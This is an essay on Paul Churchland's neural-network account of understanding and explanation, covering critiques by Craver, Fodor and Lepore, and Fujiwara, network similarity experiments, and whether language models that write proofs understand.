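If activating a detailed and accurate prototype is enough for understanding, an eighteenth-century naval surgeon understood scurvy without knowing what caused it. He could recognise the disease on sight from the bleeding gums, the exhaustion and the old wounds that opened again, and he could predict how it would develop. After James Lind's trial of 1747, he might even have known that lemons cured it. His patients clearly fitted his prototype, but he did not know why sailors fell ill, because nobody knew about vitamin C.

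Churchland's best answer is that the surgeon had a property-cluster prototype of scurvy but lacked an etiological, or causal, one. With the property-cluster prototype, he could understand a little, namely that this sailor's gums were bleeding because the man had scurvy. To understand why the sailor had scurvy, he would also have needed a causal prototype of a body running short of something it needs from food. This answer is fair, but it depends on what makes a prototype causal.

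Churchland's etiological prototypes represent typical sequences of events, but Craver replies that many sequences are typical without being causal. The national anthem regularly comes before play at American ball games, but it doesn't cause the game to start. Churchland knew of the problem, but he called the question of how the brain tells real causal processes from mere sequences a "secondary" matter and left it for another occasion. The trajectories in *Plato's Camera* give a sequence a direction, but the sequence from anthem to game also has one.

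Craver adds that activating a prototype doesn't distinguish the facts that are relevant to an explanation from those that aren't. Suppose you know a man called Ike, who belongs to a gang, left school early, weighs 210 pounds, works as a bookie, plays the guitar and idolises Johnny Ramone. When you recognise him, you activate your whole prototype of him, which includes all these facts. His gang membership may explain why he is a bookie, and his admiration for Johnny Ramone may explain why he plays the guitar, but his weight explains neither.

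Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, offer the most developed network treatment of these questions. The networks they discuss receive a context along with the object, so the output for an object can depend on what one wants to know about it. That would help with Ike, since asking about the guitar could yield Johnny Ramone. To handle causes, they propose a recurrent network that learns by predicting what will happen next.

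In 2001, Rogers and a colleague ran a simulation that shows how prediction can separate a cause from something that is merely present. They showed networks a new object that moved along the ground and jumped. For some networks, an obstacle stood where the object jumped, and for others it stood out of the way. When the obstacle disappeared, the first group predicted that the object would stay on the ground, while the second predicted that it would jump at the usual place. In effect, the first group treated the obstacle as the cause of the jump, and the second treated the object as the cause.

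Alison Gopnik, David Sobel and their collaborators showed children a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called "blickets", are placed on it. The experimenters put blocks A and B on the box together, and it lit up. Then they put A on alone. Children called B a blicket 94 per cent of the time if A failed to light the box, but only 34 per cent of the time if A lit it, although nothing further had happened to B. Gopnik's group took such results as evidence of an inborn mechanism for causal inference.

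Rogers and McClelland suggest that ordinary error correction could produce the same pattern, if the network goes back and forth between the two events until it can predict both. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each block has a strength that starts at 0, and the prediction is the sum of the strengths of the blocks on the box. The right answer is 1 if the box lights up and 0 if it does not. After each event, the strength of every block on the box changes by half the error. The first event, in which both blocks together light the box, raises each to 0.5. If A alone then fails to light it, A drops to 0.25, and the next pass through the first event raises B to 0.625. If A alone lights it, A rises to 0.75. The two strengths then add up to more than 1, so the next pass lowers B to 0.375. After three passes through both events, B is at 0.72 if A alone failed and 0.28 if A alone worked.

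Rogers and McClelland called their account of the blicket results speculative because they had not yet run the simulation. Even so, it improves on Churchland's typical sequences. A network that learns in this way can discount something that merely accompanies a cause, provided its training includes events in which one occurs without the other. Without such events, it has no safeguard against mistaking the accompaniment for the cause. For example, people with yellow fingers often get lung cancer, and a network trained without examples of smokers with clean fingers might well treat yellow fingers as the cause.

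Rogers and McClelland also discuss verbal explanations, and here they support Churchland's view that understanding does not consist of sentences. In their account, a person's judgment and their explanation of it both come from the same knowledge, which is stored in the weights and which the person cannot inspect. They cite a study in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, but explained their choice by the weave or the colour and denied that position had mattered. People's explanations often do match what guided their judgments, and Rogers and McClelland attribute this to the shared knowledge behind both.

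They think explanations satisfy us by making a surprising event less surprising. A child who finds metal parts inside a blicket may no longer feel puzzled, though the parts alone do not show how the box works. This view is close to Hempel's view of understanding and has the same weakness, since a falling barometer also makes a storm less surprising without explaining it.

### Reasoning from what one grasps

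Recent philosophers of understanding have added a requirement that Churchland did not state. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, report near-universal agreement that a person can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for example by memorizing it. Philosophers widely agree that such a person lacks some reasoning ability, but they disagree about which one. Some say it is the ability to construct or consider possible explanations, and others say it is the ability to judge how good an explanation is. The largest group says it is counterfactual reasoning, the ability to work out how the outcome would differ if the explanatory facts were different.

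The case of scurvy shows why the counterfactual requirement is attractive. The surgeon can only guess whether lemon juice would still work after being boiled for hours. Someone who knows that the cure depends on a vitamin, and that heat destroys it, can work out that the juice would be much less effective. The requirement also identifies people who overestimate their own understanding. Rogers and McClelland describe students who were sure they knew how a toilet works but left out critical parts of the mechanism when researchers asked for details.

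Churchland's account meets this requirement in part. A rich prototype includes expectations, some of which answer what-if questions about familiar variations. The account does less well with unfamiliar ones, such as the thermometer whose tube does not expand. It also says little about how people judge explanations, although Churchland's own standard of correctness requires someone to compare a prototype with its rivals.

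Matthew Brown, a philosopher whose dissertation Churchland supervised, replies on his behalf in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Brown argues that critics who demand reasoning usually picture it as a series of sentences that obeys the rules of logic. If Churchland is right, reasoning is the transformation of vectors in an activation space, and that space is the model of the world from which the thinker reasons. This answers the objection that a network cannot reason because it has no sentences, but it does not show that activating a single prototype is enough reasoning. A creature whose every thought is a transformation of vectors may or may not have the ability that Khalifa and colleagues describe.

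The psychological evidence is mixed. Khalifa and colleagues note that people's performance on reasoning problems depends heavily on what the problems are about, which some psychologists take to mean that people often do not apply general rules of inference. This fits Churchland's account, in which networks learn about particular kinds of thing. They also describe a brain-imaging experiment that fits his account less well. Participants judged arguments of the same logical form, some with meaningful content and some without. The meaningful arguments engaged language-processing regions in the left hemisphere, while the others engaged spatial regions in the right. Psychologists still dispute how to interpret the result, but it suggests that people may draw on language even when they reason about familiar things.

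## Whether trained networks understand

On Churchland's account, understanding an event consists in having the right prototype vector active in a well-trained network. The network doesn't have to be alive, so an artificial network with good prototypes understands something. The sonar network would understand very little. When an echo activates its mine prototype, the only result is that the "mine" output switches on. The network has learned nothing about what mines are made of or what happens when a ship touches one. Churchland's standards for good understanding require a rich and correct prototype, so a network's understanding should increase with the detail and accuracy of what it has learned.

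A critic could say that Churchland's account must be wrong because it credits a network that sorts sonar echoes with some understanding, which sounds odd. Churchland could reply that this sounds odd only because the network understands so little. But his reply assumes that the network's activation vector represents mines, which is harder to defend than it looks.

### What Churchland said about machines

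Churchland's own statements about thinking machines were cautious. In the 1990 article *Could a Machine Think?*, he and the philosopher Patricia Churchland asked whether a machine could have conscious intelligence. They thought the prospects were poor for programs that manipulate symbols by rules. Such programs were far slower than animals at tasks like recognising objects, and the more a program knew, the longer it took to find the relevant knowledge. They had more hope for machines built like brains, with many simple units that work in parallel, respond by degrees and send signals back to earlier stages.

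The philosopher John Searle argued that manipulating symbols could never amount to understanding, since a person who knows no Chinese could answer Chinese questions by following rules in a closed room. The Churchlands agreed that the room understands no Chinese, but replied that Searle had assumed his general conclusion. They compared his argument to that of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and rejects Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

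They therefore left open the possibility that a brain-like machine might think. Others have drawn a stronger claim from Churchland's account, that networks of the kind we now train already understand things.

### What makes an activation vector about something

In the small invented network of the rat and the rope, the rat prototype is the vector (1, 0), and nothing in those two numbers connects them to rats. When a network learns from labelled examples, the modeller supplies that connection. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) points out that the outputs of such a network mean what the modeller intends, because without an interpretation of the outputs there would be no errors to correct. If this were the only source of meaning, Gorman and Sejnowski would understand mines, but their sonar network would not.

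The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore had raised a related difficulty in 1992. Churchland had proposed that two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. Fodor and Lepore asked when two people have the same space. If each dimension stands for some feature, such as colour or size, two spaces are the same only when their dimensions stand for the same features. Churchland would then need to explain what makes a dimension stand for a feature, which is the original problem about meaning.

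Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, illustrate the difficulty with two people who think about Nebraska. One believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks, and the theory cannot compare positions in spaces with different dimensions. Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar meanings are enough. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a theory on which "dead" could mean either would make false sentences true. Shea answers that a theory of similar meanings can still treat identical meaning as the limiting case, even if two real networks hardly ever reach it.

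Churchland responded by giving up the idea that the dimensions carry the meaning. In a 1998 passage that Shea quotes, he held that a point gets its content from its position relative to the other contentful points in the space and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. He illustrated this with two imaginary networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys. If we join each network's four prototypes with straight lines, we get a solid with six edges. The two solids may lie in different places and at different angles, but if their edges match, then on his account the networks conceive of the families in the same way.

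Fodor and Lepore ask why causal relations, if they help to fix meaning, should not fix it alone. A concept could then be about dogs because dogs cause it, wherever it lies in the space. Churchland has a reasonable answer because, as Fujiwara notes, he meant the distances to capture how a thinker conceives of a thing and did not expect them to determine by themselves which thing it is. Someone who thinks whales are fish and someone who knows they are mammals are both thinking about whales, but they expect different things of them, and those expectations matter most for explanation.

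### Comparing the shapes of two spaces

Churchland proposed a way to measure how closely two such shapes match. For each pair of prototypes, let L₁ be the distance between them in one space and L₂ the matching distance in the other. Then

similarity = 1 − average of |L₁ − L₂| ÷ (L₁ + L₂)

Suppose three prototypes lie at distances 4, 5 and 6 from one another in one network and at 4, 5 and 9 in the other. The first two distances match, so each contributes 0. The third contributes 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2. The average is about 0.07, so the similarity is about 0.93.

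That score overstates the similarity. Distances of 4, 5 and 6 form an ordinary triangle, but the second network's distances of 4, 5 and 9 put its prototypes in a straight line, since 4 + 5 = 9. The measure also depends on size. A triangle with sides of 8, 10 and 12 has the same shape as the first one, but it scores 0.67 against it unless someone rescales it first.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell avoided the problem of size by using correlation, which is 1 when two sets of distances rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they are unrelated. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), written as an answer to Fodor and Lepore, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three used twelve readings of the light that a sample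 reflects, written as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth gave the network only the sample's serial number, which carried some information about colour because the list was in colour order.

For each form of input, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They recorded the hidden-layer activation vector for every sample, calculated the distance between each pair of vectors (196,251 pairs per network) and correlated these distances across networks. The correlations between networks with the same form of input were above 0.87. Across the three forms based on reflected light, they were above 0.8, although those inputs were already fairly similar. Networks given only serial numbers as input matched the others less well.

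In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another if they shared a form of input, but only 0.23 to 0.33 with the inputs, so they had not simply copied the inputs' arrangement. The result answers part of Fodor and Lepore's challenge, since one can compare two spaces without knowing what their dimensions stand for, even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions. However, networks trained on reflected light correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on serial numbers. Laakso and Cottrell attributed the lower correlation to shorter training.

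Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated the colour experiments with similar results, then tried photographs of faces from two collections, one of ten people and the other of fifteen. He first correlated the distances between all the photographs, as Laakso and Cottrell had done with colours. He then correlated only the distances between prototypes, using each person's average vector as the prototype.

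| Hidden units | People | All photographs | Prototypes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 80 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 25 | 15 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The smaller networks recognised people well, but they differed almost completely in which people they treated as similar. Their scores across all photographs were high because each network put pictures of the same person close together. This is awkward for Churchland, who located content in the distances between prototypes, because by that standard these networks have little in common. Shea would say that they can still represent the same people. On his view, content belongs to the clusters, and a matching arrangement is sufficient but not necessary for shared content.

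Brains provide better evidence for Churchland. Townsend describes a 2012 study in which Rajeev Raizada and Andrew Connolly analysed brain scans of six people who had looked at eight kinds of picture. The researchers removed the labels from one person's brain patterns and tried all 40,320 ways of putting them back. They chose the labelling that made the similarities between that person's patterns best match those of the other five people. Across the six people, this identified 44 of the 48 patterns correctly, so relative position alone carried enough information to tell which pattern went with which kind of picture.

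Fodor and Lepore remained unconvinced by this type of argument. The dimensions that Laakso and Cottrell compared were units in a network, and two matching patterns of activity match in content only if something further connects activity with content. The colour experiments provided that connection, because all the networks had learned to give the same names to the same samples. Without such a shared task, a match may have a cause other than shared content. *Alignment and Refinement* compared 21 networks, some trained on images alone and others on images and language. It found that the first layers of both kinds formed colour categories around cyan, magenta and yellow, and attributed this to efficient coding of the images.

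### The horseshoe crab

The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that distances leave out an important part of concepts, their features. People can list the features of a dog and imagine a dog without ears, which suggests that their concepts contain features they can separate and change. A defender of Churchland could reply that features may help a particular brain recognise something without being part of what the concept means. A person with colour vision may recognise a flamingo by its pink feathers and a bat may recognise it by echoes, yet both might place it in the same position relative to other birds.

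Fujiwara argues that this reply fails for explanation. Two visitors to an aquarium see an animal swimming on its back and wonder why. They have identically shaped spaces for water animals, and both recognise the animal as a horseshoe crab. Horseshoe crabs swim on their backs, and the first visitor can draw this feature from the concept to explain what the animal is doing. The second can't, because no dimension of that visitor's space responds to how an animal swims. On Churchland's later view, the two visitors have the same theory of water animals, even though only one can give the explanation.

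Perhaps the second visitor could rely on resemblances. In Fujiwara's example, horseshoe crabs lie close to fairy shrimps and backswimmers, which also swim on their backs, and far from tadpole shrimps and giant water bugs, which don't. But someone can know all these resemblances without noticing that the animals in the first group all swim on their backs.

Another possibility is to draw a line through the space to represent variation in the animals' swimming posture. Two spaces with the same shape will contain the same line. Fujiwara answers that posture may vary together with something else, such as the animal's centre of gravity, in which case the geometry can't determine which of the two the line represents. Requiring the dimensions of the two spaces to match leaves the same ambiguity. Churchland could also insist that a theory of content need not explain how people extract features. That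 would protect his theory of content, but his theory of explanation would lose the support that the theory of content was supposed to give it.

The most promising reply is that the visitors differ outside the single space. The horseshoe-crab prototype activates a further prototype, for swimming on one's back, in the first visitor's brain but not in the second's. Fujiwara sees some merit in this but asks which connections should count, and whether the visitors would also have different theories of water animals if one thought of horseshoe crabs as food and the other was afraid of them.

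Which connections matter for an explanation can depend on the question. If we want to know why the animal is upside down, the connection to posture matters but the one to food doesn't. The invented rat network also relied on a particular connection, since it predicted whiskers only because trained weights led from its hidden layer to a whisker output. Without those weights, it would still recognise the rat but wouldn't predict whiskers. Understanding therefore depends on both where a prototype lies and how the rest of the network can use it.

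A drawback of this repair is that we can't establish how well a machine understands something by comparing the shape of its activation space with that of a human brain, although such comparisons are now common in neuroscience. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how these comparisons can mislead researchers into thinking that a brain and a network work in the same way. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* adds that researchers have many competing measures of similarity and no settled view of what it means for two such systems to be similar.

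### Language models

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. In April 2026, Brown argued in an essay for the Blog of the APA that Churchland's framework also applies to them. Churchland's main works predate the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, in which the vector for each word draws on the vectors for other words in the text. Brown considers such changes in the technology large advances in engineering but mostly insignificant for philosophy. The models still consist of layers of units with weighted connections, and transformers perform some of the functions that Churchland assigned to recurrent networks.

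Brown then argues that because human language has patterns, a network trained to predict it should form maps of those patterns. If large collections of text also contain knowledge about the world, the maps should contain some of that knowledge too. Brown's reservation is that a language model gets this knowledge second-hand, through language, which Churchland often criticised as a poor way to represent the world.

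Churchland's theory of content gives more support to the idea that language models understand than his view of language did. If a bat and a person can share a conception of birds despite their different senses, it shouldn't matter much that a model's only "sense" is text. People who have been blind from birth learn from conversation that orange lies between red and yellow. In Churchland's terms, they have acquired part of the shape of colour space. A text-only model could acquire it in the same way.

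His second condition, causal relations to the environment, is harder for such a model to satisfy. The model is connected to horseshoe crabs through people who saw them and wrote about them, though most people's connection to Julius Caesar is also indirect. The networks that Laakso and Cottrell trained on serial numbers give some reason for caution. Serial numbers, like words, have only a conventional relation to the colours they stand for, and those networks matched the others least well. Still, text contains far more information about colours than a list of numbers does, and many current models also learn from images.

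The second visitor to Fujiwara's aquarium missed that horseshoe crabs swim on their backs. A language model can easily supply this fact if it was trained on books that state it, but it may only be repeating a sentence, as a student can repeat a memorised explanation. Questions that no text has answered are a better test of understanding. A model that can work out what would happen in a thermometer whose tube does not expand is doing more than recalling how thermometers usually behave.

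One could also test a network by changing a single detail in a famous riddle so that the usual answer becomes wrong. A network that only settled on the nearest prototype would tend to give the usual answer anyway. A network that gets such questions right across many subjects can separate and recombine parts of what it has learned, and activating one prototype does not explain that ability. This would show that Churchland's account of understanding needs more than prototypes, but it would not refute him, since the recombining could itself be vector processing.

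### Proofs that a computer can check

Language models now write long mathematical proofs, and programs such as Lean have checked many of them step by step. This seems at first to revive the view that understanding is deduction, because the machines that Churchland's account fits best are producing deductions, which he thought most understanding did not require.

Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, which corresponds to the first of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. This is a very good guarantee that a proof contains no mistake. But Lean would accept both the deduction of the flagpole's height from its shadow and the deduction of the shadow from the height. It doesn't distinguish proofs that make a result intelligible from proofs that merely establish it. Lean's success in checking proofs therefore supports deduction as a standard of correctness, but leaves open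 whether understanding consists in grasping a deduction.

The way a model writes a proof is closer to Churchland's picture. Its layers transform activation vectors into a prediction of the next few characters, which the model adds to the text and includes in the input for the next prediction. Vector processing therefore produces each line of the deduction. This fits Churchland's view that deduction is a skill some networks acquire, not the basic form of thought. The Churchlands' 1990 judgment about where progress would come from also proved at least partly right, since trained networks now write proofs that programmers could not get from hand-written rules alone.

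The steps a model writes out keep earlier results available for later steps, much as diagrams and equations do for scientists in Bechtel's and Giere's accounts. If a model can complete a proof only when it writes out the steps, no single activation vector contains its grasp of the whole argument. The closest concept in Churchland's work is the trajectory, but his trajectories run inside a network, while the model's passes through text that anyone can read.

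Using vectors to produce the proof also does not settle whether the network follows rules. Chater argued that a brain made of simple units may still work with something like propositions at a higher level of description, and the same may be true of a network. One test is to keep an argument's logical form but replace its familiar subject matter with invented terms. If the network's accuracy falls sharply, it was probably relying on what it had learned about particular kinds of thing, as Churchland would expect. If its accuracy holds up, it has learned something more general, and rules may explain its behaviour better than a list of its prototypes.
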